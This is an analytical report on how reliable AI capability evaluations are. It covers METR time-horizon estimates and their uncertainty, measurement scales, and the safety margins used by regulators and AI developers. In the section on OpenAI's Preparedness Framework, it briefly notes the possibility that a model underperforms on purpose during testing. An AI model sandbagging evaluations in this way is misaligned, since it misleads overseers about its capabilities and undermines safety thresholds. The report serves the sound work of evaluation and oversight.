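Here $V_1$ is how closely the tasks match the intended ability, $V_2$ is how well results with simulated users agree with results with real users, and $V_3$ is how well the grader agrees with an independent human standard. In Caban's illustration, stages with validities of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.75 give a total validity of at most 0.39.

Simple shares make it easier to see when multiplying is justified. Suppose 80% of the tasks are fair examples of the job, the simulated customer behaves realistically in 90% of runs, and the grader is right about 90% of results. If these problems are unrelated, the share of results that are sound at every stage is

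$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.65$$

The share could range from 60%, if the problems fall on different tasks, to 80%, if they all fall on the same tasks. An evaluator can safely multiply the individual shares when the problems are unrelated, or when each share covers only results that were sound at the earlier stages. In this example, the second condition would mean checking the grader only on fair tasks with realistic customers.

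Two of Caban's quantities, $V_2$ and $V_3$, are coefficients of agreement rather than shares, and probability theory does not generally justify multiplying such coefficients. Caban accepts that the formula is a conceptual model, not a proved theorem.

Multiplying the 78% score by 0.65 for validity gives 51%, but that counts every unsound result as a failure, even though some may be real successes. If about 70 of 200 results are unsound and all 70 are passes, the model passed 86 of the 130 sound ones, or 66%. If the unsound results include all 44 failures, the model passed every sound one. Low validity therefore makes the score less informative but doesn't show whether to raise or lower it.

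Caban applied the model to four well-known agent benchmarks but declined to calculate a total for any of them, because nobody had assessed the grading stage in a usable way. τ-bench, OSWorld and SWE-bench grade with fixed rules, such as running a program's tests, so there is no second grader to compare with. A fixed rule can be consistent and still wrong, as when a rule that checks for the word "Paris" accepts an answer that denies Paris is the capital of France. WebArena uses a language model to grade some tasks, but Caban found no published comparison of its grades with human ones.

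On another benchmark, a word-matching grader agreed with people hardly more often than chance, with a coefficient of 0.049. Using that figure for SWE-bench would have put its total below 0.03. Caban rejects this option because it would replace an unfounded assumption that the grader is good with an unfounded number.

The same caution would be reasonable at the earlier stages. Caban's task validity of 0.59 for SWE-bench is based on extra test cases changing 41% of a leaderboard, which is not the share of faulty tasks. For τ-bench, the 0.62 comes from airline tasks, 38% of which an agent could pass by doing nothing, but Caban pairs it with a figure for simulated customers in retail tasks.

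### Scales without equal units

A test can rank models correctly without showing how far apart they are. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies a standard distinction between types of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, so stretching part of it doesn't change the ranking. An interval scale, such as Celsius, has equal units but an arbitrary zero.

Taking 10% off a value also only makes sense on a scale with a true zero. Ten per cent less than 20°C is 18°C, but the same temperature is 68°F, and 10% less than that is 61.2°F, or about 16°C.

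The share of correct answers has a true zero and equal units as long as it only counts answers. The trouble begins when readers treat it as an amount of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which converts scores into capability with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and $\sigma$ is the curve. If $\alpha_b$ is 1, a fall in score from 60% to 50% is a loss of 0.4 units of capability, while a fall from 98% to 88% is a loss of 1.9.

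The paper starts from the simpler assumption that scores rise roughly in a straight line with capability, except where a benchmark is too easy or too hard. On a straight line, the two falls would be equal. Both versions put the models in the same order, so we can't tell from the order which is right.

Critics argue that every current capability scale has this problem. Data from many benchmarks can help fix the units, but only if all the benchmarks follow the same curve, shifted or stretched, which the critics doubt. Even equal units of success on test questions might not be equal units of the ability that people care about. They extend this argument to time horizons, since a task that takes twice as long need not require twice the ability.

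A rule that takes 10% off every score may have no fixed meaning, because its effect depends on the scale used. Suppose a model scores 88% and the threshold is 80%. Taking 10% off the score gives 79.2%, so the model fails. On the capability scale, with zero set at the benchmark's difficulty, 88% corresponds to 1.99 units. Taking 10% off that gives 1.79, which converts back to 85.7%, so the model passes. A confidence bound avoids this problem, because a lower bound above the threshold stays above it when both are converted in a way that preserves order.

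The rankings have better support. *Messier* (2026) built a scale from a separate collection of agent results, and its ranking of 74 models had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's. If the models' abilities roughly follow a bell curve, the two scales would still order about 18% of pairs differently, so a buyer choosing between models with similar scores shouldn't rely on either scale alone.

A score has clear units when the target is a share of defined tasks. For the buyer with 60 jobs, a score ten points lower means ten fewer acceptable jobs in every hundred.

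### Decisions that can't wait

Regulators and buyers can reasonably reply that they have to act now, and that a complete theory of capability may never arrive. Waiting can leave a dangerous model in use or a company without a useful one. A developer could also dismiss every alarming result by objecting that the test never properly defined the danger.

However, defining a target takes much less than a complete theory. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which people can measure directly, from a construct, which they can't. Accuracy at arithmetic is a criterion, and intelligence is a construct. The buyer's share of acceptable jobs is also a criterion, so the buyer can estimate it without a theory of intelligence.

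A regulator has a harder task, because it can't let people try to make pathogens and count the successes. It has to rely on a construct such as "real help to an attacker", and on an imperfect theory of how test scores relate to it. Researchers can at least compare such theories by their predictions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) separated capabilities from benchmark results in data from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, and its estimates predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than scaling-law models did. This is progress, but it doesn't show that the estimates can predict harm.

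### Narrowing the claim instead of lowering the number

When a score doesn't support a claim, its author can narrow the claim and leave the number alone. The laboratory score could change like this:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Original | The model has expert laboratory skills, with a score of 78%. |
| Discounted | The model has expert laboratory skills, with a score of 70% after a 10% discount. |
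| Narrowed | The model correctly answered 78% of 200 written questions about troubleshooting experiments, with one attempt at each. The 95% interval for similar questions is 72% to 84%. The test did not cover work at the bench or advice to beginners. |

Discounting the score leaves the unsupported claim in place and makes the number less accurate. If the report narrows the claim instead, a buyer who wants help with written troubleshooting can use the score, and a buyer who wants a model to supervise beginners knows what to test next.

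Salaudeen and colleagues describe the further evidence that broader claims based on GPQA would need. A claim about specialised science in general would need open-ended questions and coverage of other fields, such as medicine and engineering. A claim about general reasoning would need much more, including comparisons with real graduate exams and tests of reasoning outside science. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that developers state which claims their tests support, and why, before anyone deploys a system in a critical area such as healthcare.

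Narrowing a claim helps a buyer more than a regulator. The buyer can avoid using the model for anything the claim doesn't cover, but an attacker won't stay within those limits. A developer could also narrow a worrying result until it sounded harmless. A claim about a danger should therefore list untested routes to harm, such as longer tasks or better scaffolds, so that the regulator can decide whether to require safeguards before the tests exist.

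## How much uncertainty the interval leaves out at the frontier

A buyer or regulator who knows what a score is meant to estimate also needs to know how much of its likely error the confidence interval covers. METR's time horizons are a good test case because METR publishes its data, which several outsiders have reanalysed.

### How METR calculates a horizon and its interval

Most of METR's 2026 estimates are based on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which has 228 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks. The tasks take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt the tasks, and METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. For tasks without reliable human times, METR relies mainly on expert estimates.

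The model attempts each task several times, typically six to eight. METR then fits the logistic curve applied earlier to OpenAI's success rates. With $p$ as the chance of success and $t$ as the task's length, the curve can also be written as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, because $p$ is one half when $t = h$. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon:

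$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off one two-parameter curve instead of measuring them separately, so an error in the slope changes the ratio between them. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon with a slope of 1, and about a tenth with a slope of 0.6.

METR computes the interval with a bootstrap, which simulates repeating the whole test by resampling the data. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks in the same way, and refits the curve to get a new horizon. The interval is the middle 95% of the horizons from many repetitions.

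METR's bootstrap resamples whole tasks and families, so it mostly avoids the mistake of counting every attempt as fresh evidence. As with DROP's related questions, that mistake would make the intervals much too narrow. Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts by one model at one task were unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures. Only about 60% would be if attempts were independent and had the chances of success that METR's curve implies.

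But every repetition treats the human times as exact and fits the same kind of curve, so the interval doesn't include errors in the human times or in the choice of curve.

### The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6

In early 2026, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which much stronger models have since overtaken. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 hours, less than half the estimate, to 66 hours, five and a half times the estimate.

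Cotra attributes the interval's width to the suite being nearly saturated. The suite had only 19 software tasks estimated at more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval is far beyond anything METR tested. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours on this suite were unreliable.

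*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note by Alexander Barry for METR, shows how much the estimate changed under other reasonable analyses. The 80% figures in the first two rows of the table are calculated from percentage changes Barry reports.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11h 59m | about 1h 10m |
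| Private tasks only | 7h 11m | about 51m |
| All tasks, corrected for noise in human times | 7h 38m | 1h 16m |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5h 20m | 1h 1m |

About 15% of the tasks are public. Dropping them changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, but it cut this model's by 40%. There is some evidence against the obvious explanation, contamination. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the machine-learning tasks behind most of the drop. These tasks involve making a program faster or better, which the model was especially good at. Barry concludes that a handful of tasks can have a large effect. The bootstrap is designed to reflect this dependence on which tasks are included, and the reduced horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes is well inside the interval.

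The interval leaves out uncertainty about the choice of curve, because the bootstrap never varies it. Barry changed the data so that the model succeeded on every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. This could only improve the model's results, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original data included a few odd failures on easy tasks, which are almost impossible under a steep logistic curve. The fitted curve was therefore shallow, and a shallow curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

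Barry also tried giving all models the same slope. This version predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's standard method, and Fithian and Nguyen later confirmed that it was better on nearly all of their measures. It gives a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, which a reader in March could reasonably have preferred to the headline estimate.

### Correcting for noise in human times

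Human times are very uncertain. Barry compares different people's times on the same task and estimates that 80% of individual times are within about a factor of three of the task's true length. For researchers' estimates, the factor is about four.

Nobody can remove this noise from the data directly, but an analyst can add more and see what happens. That is the idea behind SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Barry multiplied the task lengths by random factors, refitted the curve and repeated this 200 times at each level of added noise. If $\lambda$ is the amount of added noise, with 1 meaning as much again as the data already contain, the average effect on the horizon $H$ follows

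$$\frac{H(\lambda)}{H(0)} = e^{b\lambda}$$

The analyst estimates $b$ from the simulations and then sets $\lambda$ to −1, which represents removing the original noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, adding the same amount of noise again lengthened the 50% horizon by about 57% on average, from 12 hours to almost 19. Removing the original noise therefore divides the 12 hours by 1.57, which gives 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%.

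The same correction raised the 80% horizon by 9%. If the model fails a six-hour task that METR has recorded as one hour, it will look unreliable on short tasks. If it solves a three-hour task recorded as twelve hours, it will look capable on long ones. Both errors flatten the curve, so correcting for them makes it steeper. The published figures imply that the slope rises from about 0.59 to 0.77.

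The old and new curves cross at a task length of about 1 hour 40 minutes, where both give a success rate of about 76%. The new curve is steeper, so it predicts more success on shorter tasks and less on longer ones. This lengthens the 80% horizon and shortens the 50% horizon.

The crossing point is above 50% because most of the suite's tasks were easy for this model, and the curve pivots around the tasks METR has. For a weaker model, with plenty of tasks on either side of its 50% horizon, the pivot would be closer to 50% and the horizon would hardly change. That fits Barry's finding that noise had little effect on 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5. It also fits the result with one slope for all models, where the correction lowered both horizons by the same 6%.

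The size of the correction is much less certain than its direction. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already had, the effect in individual simulations ranged from no change to a 150% increase. The reduction could therefore be anywhere from zero to 60%. The method also assumes that the trend continues into negative noise, where there can be no data to check it.

### Why a wide interval does not absorb a correction

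Barry finds that reasonable alternatives generally stay within METR's intervals, which seems to support using the interval to set the adjustment. All the figures in the table lie between 5.3 and 66 hours, although the last is only just inside that range.

A corrected estimate still has sampling noise, so if the correction for noise in human times is right, the reader should move the whole interval, not just check that the new estimate falls inside the old one. Lowering both ends by 36% gives roughly 3.4 to 42 hours. Suppose a buyer needs a 50% horizon of at least 5 hours and a regulator requires safeguards if the horizon could be 48 hours. With the original interval, the buyer accepts the model and the regulator requires safeguards, but both decisions change with the corrected interval.

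The alternatives in Barry's note also mostly lower the 50% horizon, whereas the interval extends further above the estimate than below it. A regulator who acts on the 66-hour figure is guarding against the uncertainty that comes from having too few hard tasks. That may be wise, but the known errors in the analysis give little reason to use such a high figure.

Different curves changed the 80% horizon by up to a factor of two, compared with about 1.5 for the 50% horizon. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. Horizons at 99% can't be measured in practice. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, calculates in a January 2026 note for METR that they would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty tasks. If 2% of the tasks were broken,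 no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

### Errors shared by all the human times

Human times contain random noise, and they may also be consistently too long or too short. ErnestScribbler tested both possibilities in November 2026 by carrying the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons.

Treating the human times as uncertain widened the intervals by only 14%. If the Claude Opus 4.6 interval widened by the same percentage on a logarithmic scale, 5.3–66 hours would become about 4.7–84 hours. The change is modest for such noisy data because errors in different tasks' times partly cancel.

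An error shared by every task doesn't cancel out. METR's curve depends only on the ratio of $h$ to $t$, so if every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR recorded, every horizon is also 2.3 times as long. ErnestScribbler used that factor because it matches the typical spread between people. An error of that size would move the 12-hour estimate to about 5 or 28 hours, depending on its direction, and resampling wouldn't reveal it.

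METR's treatment of failed human attempts could cause an error of this kind. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, but METR averages only the successful times. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, so the full increase is probably too large. Still, it would offset most of the correction for noise. If the two adjustments simply multiply, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon becomes 10 to 11 hours, which is close to METR's original estimate.

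Other choices shift the estimate in different directions. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the human times by about 25%. But METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need at work, because its contractors start each task without background knowledge. Applying only the upward corrections, or only the downward ones, will give a worse estimate than applying none.

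Human completion times are least reliable for long tasks. Fithian and Nguyen report that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of all tasks. The share is much higher among the longest tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five of which have measured times. The time horizons of the strongest models therefore depend heavily on researchers' guesses.

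Timing humans on more long tasks would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two human times for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work. That work could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

### Why the trend is more reliable than any one horizon

Doubling times changed much less than horizons did in ErnestScribbler's checks, moving by less than 10% in every variation. If all human times are too short by the same factor, so are the horizons of old and new models, and the ratio between them stays the same.

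An error that grows with task length can change the trend, but usually not by much. METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the error rose steadily from nothing on the shortest tasks to a factor of 2.3 on the longest, it would add or remove about 1.2 doublings, changing the doubling time by about a tenth.

The same error matters more over a shorter period. The longest horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is fewer than five doublings. If METR's times were right for one-hour tasks but too long by a factor of 2.3 for the longest tasks, a doubling time of 3.6 months would really be about 4.8 months. If the times for the longest tasks were too short by the same factor, the doubling time would really be about 2.9 months.

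Kwa reports a similar worry from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that errors in the lengths of long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen, for example, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical engineer, and the true doubling time would be shorter than estimated. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

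Errors that two models share cancel out when the models are compared, so the comparison is also more precise than their separate intervals suggest. Kwa still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Errors specific to one model don't cancel, as the private tasks showed for Claude Opus 4.6.

Similar results from METR's old and new suites provide less reassurance than an independent replication would. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that the two public releases share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs. The older suite had only 170 tasks.

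Even a reliable trend up to now does not determine future growth. Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's data and found that they fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. A forecaster has to allow for that difference separately, since the interval around one model's horizon doesn't include it.

### What the October reanalysis changes

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian and Nguyen dropped this assumption and estimated how difficulty rises with human time by fitting a flexible curve to 26 models' results. Their model also gives each task its own difficulty and allows for similarities between tasks in the same family.

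Task difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The new method substantially changed the estimates for six older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. In those cases, the assumed shape of the curve caused a larger error than the interval allowed for.

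For the strongest models, the flexible and standard curves nearly coincide. The flaw therefore affected models from the GPT-4 era most and had little effect on the frontier models of the time. Fithian and Nguyen calculated a general ability score for each model and rescaled the scores to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The rescaled scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.996, and more closely than they matched Fithian and Nguyen's own improved horizons. METR's chart may therefore represent ability on its tasks well even where the labels in minutes are wrong.

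That reassurance extends only to about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks. Fithian and Nguyen see no reason why longer tasks should continue the straight line, and another flat or steep stretch could follow. Evaluators can't detect one by reanalyzing existing results because they need results on longer tasks.

### The 27-hour horizons

Kinniment and colleagues got their 27-hour figure from new, harder tasks. On the old suite, a result like that would have fallen in the range METR called unreliable. The new tasks reduce the ceiling effect, but they don't make a day-long task any easier to time.

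Kwa says METR's intervals have normally extended about a factor of two in each direction. An interval of that width around 27 hours would run from 13.5 to 54 hours. If the human times were all off by a factor of 2.3 in the same direction, that alone would move the estimate to about 12 or 62 hours. For a buyer who needs 80% success, the slope also matters. With the two slopes implied for Claude Opus 4.6, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 2.6 or 4.5 hours. Those figures are for benchmark tasks, which are tidier than most real work.

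These errors look smaller when expressed in time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of two is 3.6 months of progress and a factor of 2.3 is a little over four. That is tolerable for a forecaster, but a regulator deciding about one particular model can't average the error over many models. The regulator should still expect the next models to cross a nearby threshold soon, even if this one hasn't.

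### Whether precision falls near a test's ceiling

A test that is too easy can't show how good an AI model is. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) describes the general problem that a benchmark gives little help in choosing between models once their scores converge within a narrow range. The estimated loss of precision depends on the statistical model used, and some statistical models can give a top AI model a smaller error than an average one, even though a wider interval seems natural.

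*A benchmark is a sensor* treats the Epoch Capabilities Index as a scale and asks how precisely one benchmark score locates a model on it. With the S-shaped curve that the index uses, an error of $\Delta s$ in the score becomes an error in capability of about

$$\Delta C \approx \frac{\Delta s}{\alpha\,s(1-s)}$$

where $\alpha$ is again how sharply the benchmark separates models. Because the curve flattens towards 100%, the same error in the score means a larger error in capability there. In the essay's example, a score of 50% on a hard mathematics test gives a capability of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75. A score of 95% gives 176, plus or minus 4.

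Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, needed capability estimates for a different purpose, to measure how fast AI prices have fallen at constant quality. Zhu combined 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks into one scale for 782 models, using

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = a(\theta - d) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's capability, and $a$ and $d$ are the benchmark's sharpness and difficulty. Zhu assumes that the error $\varepsilon$ has the same spread, 0.449, on every benchmark. If we treat $a$ and $d$ as known, and ignore any other information about the model, the standard error of its capability is

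$$SE(\theta) = \frac{0.449}{\sqrt{\sum a^2}}$$

with the sum running over the benchmarks that it took. Capability doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so a model near the ceiling pays no penalty. What matters is how many benchmarks it took and how sharp they were. A famous frontier model with 16 scores would have half the standard error of an obscure one with four similar scores. Zhu's standard errors vary enormously, from 0.033 to 3.337, with a median of 0.135.

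Much of the conflict comes from the assumption about noise. The essay assumes that the noise is constant in percentage points, while Zhu assumes that it is constant after the transformation on the left of the equation. Sampling noise from independent right-or-wrong questions lies between the two, because it shrinks near 100% but not fast enough to make up for the flatter curve. Starting from the same error of 0.75 at a score of 50%, the three assumptions give:

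| Assumption about noise | Error at a score of 50% | Error at a score of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in percentage points | 0.75 | 3.9 |
| Sampling noise from independent questions | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| Constant on Zhu's transformed scale | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The essay acknowledges that real scores vary less near the ends of the scale than it assumes, so its error of 4 is probably too large there. Zhu's assumption seems to understate the error for strong models. For a score of 98% on a 200-question test, sampling noise alone has a standard error of about 0.51 on the transformed scale, which exceeds the 0.449 that Zhu allows for all sources of error. Two more correct answers would move the transformed score by 0.70.

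The middle row is the best default for a single test. It is consistent with the standard theory behind *Enough is enough*, which describes how much each question adds to the precision of a capability estimate. Among equally sharp questions, one that a model answers correctly 50% of the time provides about 5.3 times as much information as one it answers correctly 95% of the time. A test on which the model scores 95% would therefore need over five times as many questions to be as precise as one on which it scores 50%.

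The number of tests explains the rest. METR's old suite was one test with few hard tasks, so it couldn't precisely measure a model that solved most of them. Zhu pools 64 benchmarks, and a model that scores 95% on an old one may score 50% on a new one that measures it well. The best models can therefore have small pooled errors even if each test loses precision near its ceiling, as long as someone keeps adding hard tests and the strongest models take them.

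Zhu also shows a way to use unequal errors when adjusting scores. The method, called regression calibration, pulls each estimate towards the average of models that came on the market in the same month:

$$\tilde\theta = \mu + \lambda(\hat\theta - \mu), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average and $\tau^2$, which Zhu estimates at 0.275, is the variance of true capability around it. After the adjustment, an estimate with the median standard error keeps 94% of its distance from the average, while one with a standard error of 1 keeps only 22%. Because the adjustment lowers estimates above the average and raises those below it, a buyer and a regulator could both apply it before either adds a margin.

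Even small pooled errors depend on the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Zhu uses ten such benchmarks, and six showed a pattern consistent with contamination. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but it changed the distances between them. When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, removing the six reduced the estimated annual fall in quality-adjusted prices from 59% to 32%, which was outside the original estimate's 95% interval. Zhu's preferred method gave much wider intervals, and the change stayed within them.

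## Whether regulators should use fixed margins or case-by-case judgement

Careful analysts using the same test results have estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at anywhere from about 5 to 12 hours. A rule that depends on such an estimate needs a margin. Rule-writers can set the margin as a number or let the people who judge each model decide its size. They have mostly left it to judgement for dangerous capabilities. They have more often used numbers when the question is whether a product works, though the number usually varies by product.

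### What the EU requires

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers of the most advanced models must apply a safety margin, but they choose its size. They define risk tiers in advance, mostly by what a model can do, and allow for the margin when they decide which tier a model has reached. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and allow for weak elicitation, improvements after the test, the accuracy of similar past assessments and safeguards that fail. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes this as quantifying the margin.

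A developer could base its margin on its own record. Suppose its last five assessments turned out to be 1, 2, 4, 6 and 11 points too low once outsiders had worked on the models. A margin of 11 points would have covered all five. If the next model is like the last five, there is still a one in six chance that its error will be the largest yet. Another developer with the same record might choose a margin of 6 points, and the Code does not clearly rule this out.

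The Code is stricter about elicitation, requiring developers to use methods that are at least state of the art and at least match what realistic attackers could do. This rules out the easiest way to get a low score, putting little effort into elicitation.

In a statement on the website *AI Act Documents*, the experts who chaired the Code's drafting call it a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. A developer that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

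These penalties are for breaking the Act, so to punish a developer for too small a margin, the Commission would have to argue that the margin made the whole risk assessment inadequate. The developer's experts would argue the opposite. If the Code had set a fixed margin of ten points, an official could check compliance quickly.

### How far below a threshold the companies act

Because the Code leaves so much to developers, their own policies largely determine what happens. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May on how its practices fit the Code and Californian law, but said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all acted before they were sure that a model had crossed a threshold. None of them now gives a number for how far below the threshold it starts to act.

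| | Where action begins | Who judges the remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No set distance; the company argues from all the evidence in a risk report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | At the threshold on paper, somewhat earlier in practice | An internal advisory group recommends, leaders decide and a board committee oversees |
| Google DeepMind | At an alert threshold "marginally earlier" than the critical level | Internal governance bodies |

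Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the guard bands that metrologists use. A critical capability level is one at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. An alert threshold is set below that level and should trigger an alert if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Staff then assess how close the model is to the critical level and plan a response. If they conclude that it is still far away and the risk is acceptable, they may raise the alert threshold. If progress is using up the buffer between the threshold and the critical level, they may move the threshold or test more often.

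It is hard to tell whether "marginally earlier" is early enough. If a company tested every six months, and time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months as METR found, horizons would grow by a factor of

$$2^{6/3.6} \approx 3.2$$

between tests. An alert threshold expressed as a time horizon would have to be less than a third of the critical level, which few people would call marginal.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each danger. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical needs them during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified them. In practice, OpenAI has acted before establishing that a model had reached a threshold. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it outlined how it was strengthening safeguards. In August 2026, as it explained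 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it slowed training after preliminary evidence that its model Astra "may" meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This was a significant response to an uncertain result, though milder than the halt the framework prescribes for a model that does meet the threshold.

OpenAI's framework also contains an explicit upward adjustment. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI will either find a way to elicit its real performance or use a conservative upper bound on it. The framework gives no formula for the bound. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High threshold for cyberattacks as vague, and says it is unclear how much assurance about safeguards against misuse would be enough. A precise margin would be of little use with a vague threshold, because the margin has to be measured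 from a defined point.

At all three companies, the people who judge the uncertainty work for the company that wants to release the model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of the framework, supports the new lower thresholds but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

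Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes a little further. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The trust can also request an outside review at any time.

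### How Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) set a fixed margin, aiming to design tests that would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level of real concern. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training the model would have taken without any improvements in technique. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

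If a model falls just short of triggering a test, it may have four times the effective compute by the next one. With a sixfold margin, that leaves a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 before the level of concern. Training could continue within that remaining margin while the evaluators finished their work. If the model triggered the test and the stronger safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause.

Better elicitation could make the scheme's buffer too small. Suppose that just after a test, someone invented an elicitation method worth five times the training compute, the low end of the range Davidson and colleagues found. If the model then grew fourfold, it would be 20 times past the trigger, far beyond the sixfold buffer. Testing every three months limited how long such a jump could go unnoticed, but couldn't prevent it.

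A fixed factor also covers a shorter period when progress speeds up. Anthropic's 2026 policy gives the example of effective compute growing ninefold in a year, or 81-fold if the pace of progress doubles. A factor of six would last almost ten months at the first rate and just under five at the second.

Anthropic abandoned the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because its techniques could not predict any buffer with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). Its log of policy changes records that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. Some of its tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic considered the resulting risk minimal.

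The new version dropped the factor of six and an example figure of 1% of compute for elicitation. Anthropic would instead match the effort it expected from attackers and make informal estimates of how much its models would improve. It kept the fourfold trigger for testing but lengthened the interval from three months to six, because the shorter one had led to rushed work.

One entry in the same log is a good argument for fixed numbers. Anthropic had completed a round of tests three days late, and nobody could dispute this because the policy set a limit of three months. But outsiders could not check whether the company had a sixfold buffer, even though that number is just as precise. A numerical margin constrains a developer only if someone can measure whether the developer has kept to it.

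Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set no numerical margin. It required the company to show that a model was "sufficiently below" a threshold. If the company couldn't, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic put its stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, into effect for some models in May 2025. It later said that it had applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold.

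Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, explaining that capability levels set in advance had proved far more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. A long trial it supported in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

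| Version | Distance below the threshold | What happens when the result is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A factor of six in effective compute | Pause training and investigate, unless the next safeguards are ready |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | "Sufficiently below" | Act as though the model has crossed |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | None stated | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide on the evidence |

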